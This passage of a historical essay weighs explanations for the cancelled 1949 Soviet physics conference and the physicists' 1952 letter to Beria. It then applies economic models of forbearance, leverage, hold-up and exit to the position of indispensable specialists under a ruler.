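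The versions disagree about who went to whom, what Kurchatov said, and whether Beria was involved at all. This doesn't disprove the story, since witnesses to real events also disagree about such things. The tellers' lack of independence is a bigger problem. Artsimovich, Golovin and Budker all worked for Kurchatov, so their accounts may be a single story that circulated in one institute. The story would be fairly good evidence if it came from Kurchatov himself, but neither Kruglyakov nor Orlov explains how his informant knew. Makhnev's version carries more weight because he worked for Beria and was outside the physicists' circle, but it is also the least clear about who, if anyone, then stopped the conference.

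The physicists could also have come to believe the story in good faith even if nobody had talked to Beria. Late in 1948, months before the conference was due to open, *Time* wrote that the Soviet Union had until recently left its physicists alone because it was struggling to make an atomic bomb and needed all of them. This was the obvious guess, and *Time* hardly needed a source in the Kremlin to make it. Physicists in Moscow could have made the same guess in the spring of 1949, and years of retelling could easily have turned it into a story about a conversation between two famous men.

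The same *Time* article gives a reason to doubt the guess. It reported that the exemption had just ended, because that week the authorities had "herded into line" the physicists too. The Soviet Union still had no bomb, so its need for physicists had not kept the attacks from starting.

### Whether Beria would have listened

Beria did not trust physicists. According to Lyons's account of Holloway's book, he suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong and his scientists had to calm him down, and he carried a list of those to be executed if the bomb failed to explode. He might therefore have been expected to treat a complaint about a conference as another excuse.

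Beria did not have to believe Kurchatov about relativity, or even follow the argument. The ministry and the Academy were responsible for the conference, so he lost nothing by postponing it. But he was responsible for the bomb, and if it came late, he would have to explain to Stalin why he had ignored a warning from his chief scientist. Even if he thought there was only one chance in twenty that the warning was sound, postponing the conference was the safe choice. This is the easiest part of the bomb explanation to accept, provided that somebody did warn him.

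### Kojevnikov's objections

Several historians find the whole story convincing, among them Anatoly Sonin, whose archival studies did much to make the conference known. Ethan Pollock's *Stalin and the Soviet Science Wars* (2006) also connects the cancellation with the bomb. Vizgin supports the story by arguing, from a large body of material, that physicists used their nuclear work to protect themselves from ideological attack throughout the 1940s and 1950s. Vizgin and colleagues call the nuclear physicists' intervention the most convincing explanation, and credit Kurchatov, the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov and Vavilov with acting together.

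Holloway, whose 1994 book did most to spread the story in English, said in a 2017 lecture that it "appears" that leading physicists in the project warned Beria and, through him, Stalin. He called this explanation plausible but said there is no documentary evidence for it. He added that the organising committee was so divided that the conference might have become highly contentious.

Kojevnikov gives four reasons for disbelieving the "nice story", the first being that no document records the appeal. Kurchatov could have raised the matter at one of his regular meetings with Beria, and Beria and Stalin could have settled it in conversation. Historians would probably have found a written appeal by now, since the letter physicists wrote to Beria in 1952 survived. So if there was an appeal in 1949, it was most likely oral, and the lack of a document is only mild evidence against it.

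Archival work since 2006 has not changed this. In 2014 Vizgin and colleagues printed the full text of Vavilov's conference speech for the first time, with the insertions he made under pressure. Ginzburg's undelivered speech and a long study by Konstantin Tomilin of physicists in the anti-cosmopolitan campaign had come out a few years earlier. These publications reveal more about the organising committee but nothing about Beria's office. In the 2014 volume Tomilin still presents the bomb and Vavilov's manoeuvring as two "versions" of what happened, without choosing between them.

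Kojevnikov also objects that the Secretariat took the decision and that there is no evidence Beria or Stalin took part. This objection has some force for Stalin. He took sides in biology, where he edited the main speech, and in linguistics, where he published his own views. But as Holloway points out, he gave no judgement on physics in 1949 or 1952, and nobody invoked the Central Committee's authority for or against the theories.

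This argument has less force against the claim that Beria intervened. Malenkov, who received Kaftanov's letters and sat in the Secretariat when it postponed the conference, had been a member of Beria's Special Committee since 1945, as had Kurchatov and Makhnev. A few words to Malenkov after a meeting would have been enough, and would have left no trace in the Secretariat's papers. This does not show that anyone spoke to him, but we would expect to find a decision by the Secretariat whether or not anyone did.

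Kojevnikov also doubts that Kurchatov was in a position to ask for the cancellation, because in March 1949 he had not yet shown that he could build a bomb, and his standing was neither secure nor very high. This is a little too strong, since Kurchatov did have access to Stalin. Lyons mentions that Stalin summoned him in January 1946 and promised unlimited government backing, with cars and dachas for the leading scientists.

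More importantly, a ruler's respect for a man is different from his need for him. In the spring of 1949 the reactor in the Urals had been running since the previous summer, and the first bomb test was five months away. If Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, had been removed then, or his staff had spent the summer confessing to idealism, the project would have lost time when Stalin was most impatient for a result. After the test Kurchatov had far more prestige, but the state also had a working design and people who had built it once, so it may well have needed him most just before the test.

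Historians disagree about this. In the volume edited by Vizgin and colleagues, Tomilin writes that it was the successful test that gave Soviet physics its "atomic shield". If so, the shield came five months too late to protect anyone in March.

Kojevnikov's remaining objection is that nobody could argue to a Soviet leader, even in unofficial political talk, that true philosophy might harm true physics. He is surely right that Kurchatov could not have said that. But Kurchatov could have said that the university's critics had the philosophy wrong, or he could have left philosophy out and talked about deadlines, as he does in Budker's version. The physicists who wrote to Beria in 1952 told him that an attack on quantum mechanics would harm the teaching of physics and so interfere with the project. It was safe to say this at least by then, but the physicists had already produced two kinds of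 bomb, while Kurchatov had none when the conference was cancelled in 1949.

### Vavilov and the rules of the game

Kojevnikov himself attributes the cancellation to "a subtle intrigue" by Vavilov, who kept his signature off Kaftanov's request for a May date. A busy Secretariat then let through a postponement that set no date. Vizgin and colleagues print the one-sentence decision, which amends the January approval and postpones the conference "in view of" its unpreparedness. Omitting a date was enough to end the conference without anyone having to oppose it.

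This fits Kojevnikov's (1998) account in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, which treats the late-Stalinist discussions as games in which the rules of public behaviour were fairly stable but the result was open. For example, the philosophers who criticised Aleksandrov's textbook in June 1947 knew that Stalin disliked it but had to guess why. Their criticisms were inconsistent with one another, and Andrei Zhdanov, the Politburo member in the chair, summed up by combining the slogans of the rival camps.

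If this is right, we can't assume the leadership had a plan for physics that only a very powerful reason could have overturned. The discussions ended in many different ways. Lysenko's biology won a monopoly in 1948, but in 1950 Stalin silenced the anti-Western school in linguistics, and the traditional, internationally accepted approach returned. The 1951 meeting on political economy apparently ended without a resolution, and the one on the origin of the planets was almost academic. Chemists held a major discussion that left their hierarchy in place. Pechenkin finds that the campaigns did no great damage to research in physics or chemistry, though they encouraged conformism and narrowed what people were willing to study. A science could evidently avoid a monopoly like Lysenko's without a figure as important to the state as Kurchatov.

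The unpredictability of these other meetings weakens the bomb explanation, because it makes the survival of physics less surprising. But most of those meetings did take place. Unpredictability does not explain why someone called off the physics conference before it began, after three months of rehearsal and with a resolution ready.

The rules do not exclude an appeal to Beria either. Lysenko won in 1948 by appealing directly to Stalin, because under the rules he could not complain about criticism from below. Physicists who went to Beria would have been doing much the same thing. So everything Kojevnikov says about the rules is compatible with the bomb explanation.

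The 1947 discussion is also a precedent for Shepilov's excuse. The Central Committee was dissatisfied with the first meeting on Aleksandrov's book, held that January. Andrei Zhdanov called it "pale", "skimpy" and ineffective, and the philosophers had to repeat the discussion in June with more people from outside Moscow. Officials did sometimes find a discussion inadequate, then, and with the main speech still unfinished, Shepilov may have meant what he wrote. But the physicists, unlike the philosophers, never got a second attempt.

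The case for Vavilov himself is entirely circumstantial. No document shows him speaking to Shepilov or asking the Secretariat for anything to do with the conference. Anything he achieved on 9 April also came too late to explain why the conference had not opened on 21 March. In Tomilin's account, preparations had stopped completely by mid-March, while the intrigue that Kojevnikov describes took place in April.

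The events of that summer do not suggest that Vavilov controlled Agitprop either. On 14 July 1949 he gave a shortened version of his speech to a meeting of heads of departments of philosophy and Marxism-Leninism. He cut the whole section on the philosophical errors of Soviet physicists, which supports the view that he had never wanted to attack them. Agitprop officials had objected to the text in advance and made him wait a day. They complained, among other things, that it did not mention the Central Committee's decisions on ideology, and he answered with a single vague sentence. Afterwards a memorandum to Suslov reported "serious errors" in the talk, and the Party officials decided not to publish it, or even the minutes of the meeting.

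As far as anyone knows, Vavilov suffered nothing worse. But in July, six weeks before the bomb test, Party officials were still policing what he, the president of the Academy, said about the philosophy of physics. If Stalin had told Beria in March to leave the physicists in peace, either nobody told the propaganda department or the instruction covered only the conference.

### Secrecy, a divided committee and a bargain

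Kojevnikov lists three other explanations. Murad Akhundov proposed in 1991 that the leadership cancelled the conference for security reasons. The leadership might have worried because some 600 people from all over the country would have spent days arguing about which physicists had served the motherland, and the best defence of Landau or Tamm was secret. But this was equally true in January, when the Secretariat approved the conference, and the committee had already let more than a hundred people take part in its open sessions.

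The secrecy explanation is also close to the bomb explanation, since the atomic project would still have stopped the conference. But the physicists would have escaped as a side effect, without any threat of delay and without anyone having weighed how much they were worth. That would make it a very different case for judging whether being indispensable protects people.

Tomilin suggested in 1993 that the physicists won the argument inside the organising committee, so that by the later sessions the conference could no longer do what its sponsors wanted. He keeps part of this idea in his 2014 commentary in the volume by Vizgin and colleagues. He argues there that a conference of department heads alone would have tended to attack relativity and quantum mechanics, and that Vavilov completely changed the course of the sessions by bringing in the Academy.

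The Academy's side won some points about Mandelstam, Fock and Tamm. But the same committee ended with a draft resolution against six people, two of whom it had told to confess, so the outcome was hardly a victory for the physicists. It is easier to believe Holloway's milder suggestion that the leadership may have seen the quarrels in the committee and not wanted them repeated before an audience of 600.

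Vladimir Esakov proposed that Vavilov gave Topchiev, the committee's chairman, the post of scientific secretary of the Academy in return for the cancellation. The timing is suggestive, because the Secretariat took up Topchiev's election to the Academy immediately before it turned to the conference, and Kojevnikov allows that this could have been part of the intrigue. As chairman, Topchiev was also the natural person to tell Agitprop that the conference was not ready.

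However, Topchiev was only a deputy minister, so he could hardly have ordered the cancellation, though he could have helped bring it about. His own minister was still asking for a new date a week before the decision. Vavilov may also have had other reasons for wanting him, since the Academy could use an experienced administrator whom the Party trusted.

### Comparing the explanations

The table compares the five explanations on the dated facts and on the charge against Landau.

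| Explanation | Nothing opens on 21 March | Kaftanov asks for a May date on 2 April | No date set on 9 April | Draft resolution blames Landau | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | fits, if the warning came by mid-March | awkward, unless he had heard only of a delay | fits | fits: the project could lose him | late hearsay |
| Vavilov's manoeuvre | unexplained | fits: Vavilov did not sign | fits | no bearing | missing signature; probable presence on 9 April |
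| Secrecy | fits, if someone noticed the risk late | awkward, for the same reason as the bomb | fits | fits: nobody could cite his secret work | none |
| Committee turned by the physicists | possible | awkward: the sponsor still wanted it | possible | counts against it | some charges failed |
| Bargain with Topchiev | unexplained | awkward: his own minister was pressing on | fits | no bearing | order of the agenda |

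Kaftanov's letter of 2 April, which proposed a new date for the conference, is the hardest fact to reconcile with the usual version of the bomb explanation. If Stalin had ruled against the conference in mid-March, Kaftanov, as the minister in charge of it, should have known within a fortnight, and a Soviet minister who knew would not have proposed a new date. Perhaps he had heard only that the timing was bad. That would be compatible with Beria having spoken privately to Malenkov, but much less so with the story in which Stalin cancels the conference in one sentence.

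Different people may have kept the conference from opening in March and made the delay indefinite in April. Beria, prompted by Kurchatov or simply nervous about his deadline, is a good candidate for the first step. The papers point to Shepilov for the second, with Vavilov possibly behind him. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have persuaded Stalin that Bohr was a materialist, or even to have told him about the conference.

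On this evidence, it seems more likely than not that concern for the bomb played some part, mainly because the timing fits, the channel through Malenkov existed and Beria lost nothing by the delay. The testimony, especially Makhnev's, adds a little support. The full story, with Kurchatov's bold reply and Stalin's joke about shooting, is much less secure, and its details are too uncertain to support an argument. A note from Beria's office to Malenkov, dated between the committee's last session on 16 March and the Secretariat's decision on 9 April, would settle most of the question, but no historian has yet reported finding one.

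## The 1952 letter to Beria: a documented appeal to the bomb

In 1952, leading members of the Soviet atomic project wrote to Beria to complain that philosophers and some physicists were still attacking the theories that nuclear physicists used. They told him that such attacks would harm the project, which had tested three atomic bombs by then. No document from 1949 shows a physicist asking Beria for this kind of protection.

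### Maksimov in the navy's newspaper

On 13 June 1952 *Krasny flot* (Red Fleet), the navy's newspaper, published Maksimov's article "Against Reactionary Einsteinianism in Physics". Pechenkin quotes its main claim, that Einstein's views on space, time, simultaneity, motion and energy contradicted the foundations of natural science. Maksimov wrote that dialectical materialism proved that space and time were objective forms of the existence of matter.

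The quoted passage treats "relative" as "subjective", although the instruments in Einstein's theory would record the same lengths and times even if nobody read them. The passage and the article's title show that Maksimov's main target was relativity, although Holloway describes the article as an attack on quantum mechanics. Three months later Stalin signed a decree to develop a nuclear submarine for the same navy.

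Fock had been arguing with Maksimov since 1938. According to Martinez and Lacki, Maksimov then edited an influential Marxist journal and invited Fock to denounce the idealist views of eminent scientists. Fock instead sent him a defence of Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics and an attack on the Marxist philosophers who were criticising modern science. Fock had read Lenin and Engels and considered himself a dialectical materialist, so critics would have found it hard to dismiss him as an idealist who didn't know Marxist philosophy.

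On 18 July 1952 Fock wrote to the Central Committee Secretariat that articles like Maksimov's were harmful, and asked for help publishing a reply. Vizgin and colleagues report that he got no answer. Meanwhile, officials in the Central Committee's science department were again discussing whether to hold a conference like the one planned for 1949, and Yuri Zhdanov wrote a memorandum about it on 14 August.

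That same July the Academy's own press was printing *Philosophical Questions of Modern Physics*, a collection physicists remember as the "green book". Its editors included Maksimov, the philosopher I. V. Kuznetsov and Terletsky, the university physicist who had worked for the atomic project. Several contributors condemned "reactionary Einsteinianism" and the "reactionary theory of complementarity", and accused leading Soviet theorists of cosmopolitanism. Vizgin and colleagues see the book as an attempt at revenge for the cancelled 1949 conference, but find its general tone much more moderate than that of the speeches to the organising committee.

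Neither side liked the book. On 17 November *Pravda* complained that its criticism was timid, and on the same day Fock and other physicists condemned several of the book's articles at a meeting at FIAN. Fock later pointed out that not one article in the book accepted relativity and quantum mechanics without reservations. Prokhorov (2009), in *V. A. Fock, a Classic of the Twentieth Century*, retells a story about another FIAN discussion that year, in which Fock told the philosophers that in 25 years of argument the physicists had learned dialectical materialism and the philosophers had learned no physics. He then put his hearing aid in his briefcase, walked down the long aisle and shut the door rather loudly behind him.

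Prokhorov also describes a meeting from about the same time where Fock answered the opponents of modern physics point by point in front of Kaftanov, the minister who had sponsored the 1949 conference. Kaftanov concluded that it would be barbarous to discard relativity and quantum mechanics. If he did say this, the theories themselves were probably in less danger than Maksimov's language suggests.

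### The quarrel over mass and energy

In October 1952, *Uspekhi fizicheskikh nauk* (Advances in the Physical Sciences), a leading Soviet physics journal, opened a discussion of how physicists should understand E = mc².

The formula gives the energy a body at rest has because of its mass, so a body that gives off energy also loses mass, as a uranium nucleus does when it splits. In everyday life the loss is far too small to weigh, but in nuclei it can be measured. A helium nucleus consists of two protons and two neutrons, yet it weighs about 0.75 per cent less than those four particles separately. The difference corresponds to 28 million electronvolts. This is the binding energy, which is released when the four particles come together and is needed to pull them apart again.

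Nuclear physicists routinely used E = mc² and a table of accurately measured masses to calculate how much energy a reaction would release, even if nobody had carried it out yet. For example, when deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse into helium and a neutron, the products weigh just under 0.4 per cent less than the ingredients, which corresponds to an energy release of 17.6 million electronvolts. Without the formula, physicists could still have measured the energies of reactions directly, one by one, as they could with fission, but they could not have explained why the energies matched the differences in mass. The formula mattered more in 1952 than in 1949, because Tamm's group was now designing a hydrogen bomb that depended partly on fusion.

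The critics objected to the common statement that mass "turns into" energy, not to any of these calculations. Many Marxists thought of mass as a measure of the amount of matter and of energy as a measure of its motion. If mass turned into energy, matter would apparently disappear, leaving motion with nothing that moved. Lenin had attacked this idea in the work of the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who wanted to explain the world in terms of energy alone.

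In the editorial that opened the discussion, the editors called the law a great success of modern physics and mentioned its use in calculating binding energies. But they dismissed the supposed disappearance of matter as pseudoscience. They argued that the formula relates the mass and energy of the same object at the same moment, so it cannot describe one turning into the other.

They had a point. If a 20-kiloton bomb exploded inside a perfectly sealed box that let out no heat or light, the box would weigh the same as before. It would get lighter only as the heat leaked out, carrying away about a gram of mass in all. A materialist could accept this without changing any calculations, as Vavilov had found when he objected to the word "annihilation".

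The editorial's politics are harder to defend. The editors credited the law to the Russian physicist Pyotr Lebedev's experiments on the pressure of light and to "the theory of fast motions", and never mentioned Einstein. They also expressed regret for publishing a 1948 article in which the physicist T. P. Kravets called energy a form of matter.

The wrong words were so easy to use that Maksimov had used them himself. In the same issue Kuznetsov, his fellow editor of the green book, accused him of writing in 1947 that matter turns into energy. Maksimov protested that he had only reported a conjecture by the nineteenth-century chemist Aleksandr Butlerov, and that Kuznetsov was deceiving his readers. In a reply printed in March 1953, Kuznetsov quoted Maksimov's own statement, twenty lines later in the book, that twentieth-century science had proved the conjecture.

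In December 1952, the editors of *Uspekhi* complained in an editorial that they had invited physicists to discuss the relation between fields and particles and that not one theorist had responded. Most theorists were also ignoring the articles on relativity that *Voprosy filosofii* had been publishing for months. The editors praised Soviet physicists for ending the American atomic monopoly, but a few pages later they scolded them for their poor grasp of Marxism and for leaving Einstein's interpretation of relativity uncriticised for decades.

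### Thirteen signatures

At the end of 1952 the physicists appealed to Beria. Vizgin and colleagues list thirteen signatories:

- Igor Kurchatov
- Igor Tamm
- Isaak Kikoin
- Lev Artsimovich
- Sergei Sobolev
- Georgy Flerov
- Abram Alikhanov
- Andrei Sakharov
- Mikhail Leontovich
- Igor Golovin
- Mikhail Meshcheryakov
- Anatoly Aleksandrov
- Dmitry Blokhintsev

Beria could hardly ignore these physicists. Besides Kurchatov, they included Alikhanov, who had directed the building of the project's heavy-water reactors, and Sakharov, who had proposed the hydrogen bomb design that Tamm's group was working on.

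They asked Beria to help get Fock's reply to Maksimov published. According to Holloway, they argued that Maksimov's attack would harm physics teaching and so interfere with the atomic project. They also told Beria that relativity and quantum mechanics were the theoretical basis of nuclear physics and technology, and that both theories were "deeply materialist in their essence".

The argument about teaching assumed only that the project would gradually get worse recruits, not that the next bomb would fail. But people in the project had other explanations for the weaknesses of Soviet physics. In March 1952 Khariton had written a memorandum on why Soviet nuclear physics lagged behind American. Vizgin and colleagues list three of his reasons: research covered too few areas, weapons calculations took up the best theorists' time, and there was too much secrecy. Two of these were effects of the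 bomb project itself, and none concerned philosophy.

Blokhintsev's signature is surprising, because he had contributed an article to the green book attacking Bohr's school. He held that quantum mechanics describes large collections of similarly prepared particles rather than single particles, and he thought this made the theory properly materialist. Fock disagreed, and they argued about it in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1952. Pechenkin reports that Blokhintsev accused Fock of leaning towards idealism, which was a dangerous accusation to make against a colleague. Yet he signed a letter asking for Fock's article to be published. Physicists who disagreed about philosophy, and were even willing to use the campaign's vocabulary against each other, could still unite against Maksimov.

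Fock's article, "Against the Ignorant Criticism of Modern Physical Theories", appeared in the first issue of *Voprosy filosofii* for 1953. Vizgin and colleagues and Pechenkin all credit the letter with getting it published, but do not describe what Beria did. A philosophy journal was outside his responsibilities, so he presumably asked someone in the Central Committee or at the journal to publish the article.

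Other things may have helped. Martinez and Lacki report that Fock had already persuaded the Academy to state that the green book did not represent its official position. The journal had also published him earlier in 1952, so its editors were not refusing everything he wrote. Still, the most important difference was probably who was asking. Fock had asked the Secretariat for help in July and heard nothing, while publication followed the request to Beria within a few months at most.

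The physicists got the article they had asked for, and officials again put off a big conference on philosophy and physics. But the journal also printed an article by Maksimov, placed after Fock's. Maksimov published little of importance after that. Nikolai Ovchinnikov, one of his fellow editors on the green book, remembered him saying that if his writings were confused and erroneous, he would not write any more.

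Fock's success did not free physicists from having to justify their theories in Marxist terms. He later explained to Tamm, in a letter quoted by Martinez and Lacki, that to protect a theory from the philosophers, a physicist had to admit its author's philosophical errors himself and separate them from the theory. This worked for relativity, but it meant conceding that Einstein had made such errors. In February 1953 a commission at FIAN presented a report that criticised Mandelstam's lectures and in effect classed him as a follower of Mach. Fock refused to sign it. Leontovich, who had signed the letter to Beria, objected that people could read the report as denying the physical content of relativity, but *Uspekhi* published it anyway.

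### What follows for 1949

The letter is the clearest support for Vizgin's view that physicists used their nuclear work as a shield. They made the argument in writing to Beria and got what they asked for, probably while Stalin, who died in March 1953, was still alive.

The letter also weakens Kojevnikov's objection that Kurchatov could not have put such an argument to a Soviet leader in 1949. The physicists presented the theories as materialist, and so portrayed Maksimov as a bad philosopher as well as a bad physicist. Kurchatov could have portrayed the university's critics the same way.

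Appealing to Beria in 1949 may still have been too risky. In 1952 the physicists wanted to publish a reply to a newspaper article, whereas in 1949 they would have been asking him to stop a conference that the Secretariat had approved. By 1952 they could also quote Stalin, who had written in his 1950 essay on linguistics that no science could flourish without a battle of opinions and freedom of criticism. Both the editors of *Uspekhi* and Maksimov used the phrase. It supported a request to publish one more article, but would have been much harder to reconcile with a request to cancel a discussion.

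The bomb tests make 1952 even harder to compare with 1949. By the end of 1952 the physicists had shown that they could build atomic bombs, and the state was waiting for them to finish a hydrogen bomb, which they first tested in August 1953. Beria therefore had reason both to trust them and to need them, whereas in March 1949 he only needed them. The letter cannot show whether trust or need moved him in 1952, or whether need alone would have been enough in 1949.

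The letter is also not evidence that anyone appealed to Beria in 1949. It may even make the later testimony less reliable, because Artsimovich and Golovin, the sources of two of the four versions of the Kurchatov story, both signed it. When they later described how physicists had gone to Beria and stopped an attack on their science, they may have mixed in memories of 1952. The physicists may also have turned to Beria in 1952 because he had helped them before, but then it is a little odd that Fock tried the Secretariat first and that the project's leaders waited about half a year after Maksimov's article before writing to Beria.

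## When being needed gives specialists power

In the 1952 letter, the physicists warned Beria that the atomic project would suffer if attacks like Maksimov's continued. They did not threaten to stop work, and it is hard to imagine them doing so. A threat would have been a promise to cause the damage themselves, whereas they described damage that would happen whatever they wanted. People whom a ruler needs may be able to warn him without being able to threaten him, so "power" is too loose a word for what they have.

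People are indispensable when a ruler or employer needs their work and cannot get it elsewhere in time. Being indispensable does not by itself give them power. Ancient Athens depended on slaves to mine its silver, but the slaves had no say in how the city treated them.

Specialists enjoy forbearance when a ruler or employer spares them because he would lose too much by harming them. If Stalin really told Beria to leave the physicists in peace because he could always shoot them later, he was showing them only forbearance.

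Leverage is the power to win a concession by credibly threatening to withhold work. Orchestra players have it if, an hour before a sold-out concert, they can refuse to go on stage until the management agrees to pay them overtime.

Forbearance requires only that a ruler consider what he would lose by harming specialists. They don't have to do anything, or even know that they were in danger. They have leverage only if they are able to refuse him and he expects them to do so.

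### A model of forbearance

Suppose a ruler is thinking of purging a group of specialists. The purge would bring him a gain G, perhaps because he distrusts them or wants to please their rivals. They are working on a project that is worth V to him if it succeeds. Without them, its chance of success would fall by d if nobody could take over their work, but other people can do a share r of it well enough and soon enough. The purge therefore costs him (1 − r)dV on average, and he holds back while

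(1 − r)dV > G.

Let V = 100, d = 0.4 and G = 15. These numbers are only illustrative. If the specialists are irreplaceable, so that r = 0, a purge costs the ruler 40 and gains him 15, and they are safe by a wide margin. The margin shrinks as others learn to do their work:

| Share of the work others can do (r) | Expected cost of a purge | What the ruler does if G = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | holds back |
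| 0.3 | 28 | holds back |
| 0.6 | 16 | holds back, just |
| 0.625 | 15 | has no reason to prefer either |
| 0.8 | 8 | purges |

Protection ends at r = 0.625, when others can do nearly two-thirds of the work but not the rest, so specialists can lose their protection while they are still very useful. They may also get little warning. The ruler still has a reason to leave them alone at r = 0.6, though a weaker one than at r = 0, so they can't tell how safe they are from how well he has treated them so far.

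Protection also ends if the project becomes less valuable. With r = 0, the ruler goes ahead with a purge once V falls below 37.5. This could easily happen after the specialists reach the main goal, since a ruler who would do almost anything to get his first bomb may care much less about improving the tenth. Smaller changes can also end protection when they occur together. If others can do 30 per cent of the work and the project has lost half its value, the ruler loses only 14 by a purge and goes ahead, though neither change would have been enough alone.

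Konstantin Sonin, an economist who studies dictatorships, called his own work on the subject a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013). He meant that such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often no good for precise estimates. The model here has the same limit, since nobody could have measured d for Soviet physics in 1949. There is also no sign that Stalin did such a calculation.

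### What the ruler knows, and who tells him

The ruler acts on his own estimate of d, which may be far from the true value. Specialists have an obvious interest in exaggerating d, and he knows that. In the example, suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they are telling the truth and that otherwise the purge would do no damage. The expected damage is then 12, so he carries out the purge, even if they are in fact telling the truth. He holds back only if he thinks the chance is at least 37.5 per cent.

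This is one reason a patron matters. Someone who sees the ruler regularly can pass on a warning and vouch for it. He may also act on it himself, because his gains and losses differ from the ruler's. Beria, for instance, had almost nothing to gain from the physics conference (his G was close to zero), so even a doubtful warning would have given him enough reason to postpone it.

But specialists who depend on a patron also depend on him keeping his position. If he loses it, they need someone else to explain to the ruler why they are needed, and the patron's successor may favour other specialists.

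### Needing a group without needing its members

A ruler who wants to purge specialists can usually choose which ones, and he may need the group without needing any particular member. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates this with a luxury yacht. The yacht can't sail without a skipper, but plenty of people can do the job, so the present skipper has almost no bargaining power unless he owns the yacht.

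Hart and Moore also define a "key group", for cases between one irreplaceable person and a crowd of replaceable ones. An asset is useful only if more than half of the group work with it. Suppose that 20 physicists form such a group, so the project needs any 11 of them, and that the ruler's gain of 15 is spread evenly, at 0.75 per physicist. He can purge nine, gain 6.75 and lose nothing. Purging a tenth physicist would gain him another 0.75 but lose him 40. He therefore has a strong reason to keep 11 physicists, but no individual is indispensable until he has purged the other nine.

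Real groups have no such sharp limit, and frightened survivors probably work less well. A ruler who doesn't know whether the project needs 11 people or 18 may also leave all of them alone. But the example shows how a state could depend on its physicists and still let a committee condemn Landau.

An employer can also make a group less indispensable by employing more people than the work requires. Stole and Zwiebel (1993), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, study firms whose important employees can renegotiate their pay or quit at any time before production. They assume that the firm can't bring in outsiders at that stage because new people need training. They also assume that the firm and each employee split the gain from staying together equally.

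Suppose an engineer produces output worth 100 and could earn 10 elsewhere. If the firm has no other engineer, keeping this one creates a gain of 90. The two sides split that gain equally, so the engineer earns 55 and the firm keeps 45. Now suppose the firm hires a second engineer, who adds nothing to output. If either engineer leaves, the firm can still produce everything with the other, so neither can ask for much. By Stole and Zwiebel's formula, each earns about 22 and the firm keeps about 57. The firm's profit rises, even though output is unchanged, because the second engineer weakens the first one's bargaining position.

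These figures follow the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2015), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found that the bargaining procedure Stole and Zwiebel described does not lead to these wages, and proposed another that does. So the exact figures depend on how the parties bargain, but the reason for keeping a spare engineer is clear without them.

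Stole and Zwiebel find that the same firm will choose a less efficient technology if that technology lets a few people produce most of the output. The firm may never intend to run with so few people, but being able to do so helps it bargain. Equipment that could replace some staff, including an AI system, would therefore have some value to an employer even while unused.

An employer can also reduce its specialists' power without meaning to. In December 1948 the Soviet government ordered the training of more nuclear specialists, which would have made the existing ones easier to replace once the students graduated. Nothing suggests that the government intended this effect.

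### Hold-up

Leverage is close to what economists call hold-up. One party spends money or effort on something useful mainly in its dealings with a second party, which then demands better terms, knowing that the first can't get its investment back. Oliver Williamson, and separately Klein, Crawford and Alchian, argued that hold-up happens because nobody can write a contract detailed enough to settle in advance how to divide the gains. Hart and Moore build on this work.

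In Hart and Moore's example, the yacht's chef can learn, at a cost of 100, a special cuisine that only one customer, a tycoon, wants and values at 240. Nobody can write a long-term contract, so they bargain after the chef has learned the cuisine. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover his costs, so he never learns the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef shares only with him and gets 120, so he learns it.

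A nuclear physicist in the Soviet Union was in some ways like this chef. He could use much of his training only with reactors and materials that the state owned, and the state was also the only customer for his work. But the state had spent enormous sums on plants that were useless without people like him. If hold-up worked the same way under a dictatorship, he and the state would have split the gains about equally.

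The physicists didn't get an equal split, because that depends on free bargaining. If the chef refuses to cook, he loses only his fee and the money he spent on learning. A physicist was just as necessary, but he couldn't safely refuse because Stalin could do much worse to him.

Even in an ordinary firm, the owner has an advantage over the people he needs. Williamson held that an employee is less likely than an independent contractor to hold up the other side, but according to *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, he never explained exactly why. Hart and Moore's explanation is that the customer of an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm, including its workers and equipment, while an owner can dismiss workers one at a time and keep the equipment. If he needs the group but not any particular member, he can bargain with replaceable individuals instead of an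 indispensable group.

### Leaving and complaining

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Leaders are more likely to listen to complaints from people who might otherwise leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, may be the first to go. Loyalty keeps some of them in place for longer. All this assumes that members can leave and that the leaders lose something when they do.

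Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* describes an organisation whose leaders can prevent exit by choosing a policy that members will tolerate. Members lose something by leaving. They also give something up to gain a voice in setting policy, but that voice gets them a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves.

As an invented example, suppose a laboratory's director would lose 40 if the staff left, and the staff would lose 10. If the staff have no voice, he can make their lives worse by up to 10 before they leave. Voice lets them bargain over the whole 50 that the two sides would lose. If they get half of it, they end up 25 better off than if they had left, and 15 better off than at the start, ignoring what they lose by using voice.

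If the government now closes the border and punishes people who resign, the staff would lose 100 by leaving. The director needs them as much as before, since he would still lose 40 if they left, but he can now make their lives worse by up to 100 without losing anyone. Soviet physicists were in roughly this position because they could not take their skills to another country. They could still complain, as they did in 1952, but mostly by arguing that the state's own interests were at risk.

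Governments can also punish specialists for leaving in crueller ways, for instance by holding their families responsible. Such threats reduce specialists' leverage without making them less indispensable. They also weaken forbearance, because they give the ruler options between purging people and leaving them alone. The Soviet police ran prison design bureaus where arrested engineers developed aircraft. If imprisoned specialists still do three-quarters of their former work, the ruler in the earlier example loses only 10 by arresting them and gains 15, so he has good reason to imprison them even though shooting them would be foolish.

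### Refusing together

People who can bear the consequences of refusing still need enough others to refuse with them. In the group of 20 physicists, the project stops only if ten refuse at once. If only nine refuse, the project continues, and the ruler can punish them without harming it. Each physicist has to believe that at least nine others will join him, and he has to find this out without talking to an informer. Even then he may prefer to let others take the risk, since he will benefit from any concession they win whether or not he joins them.

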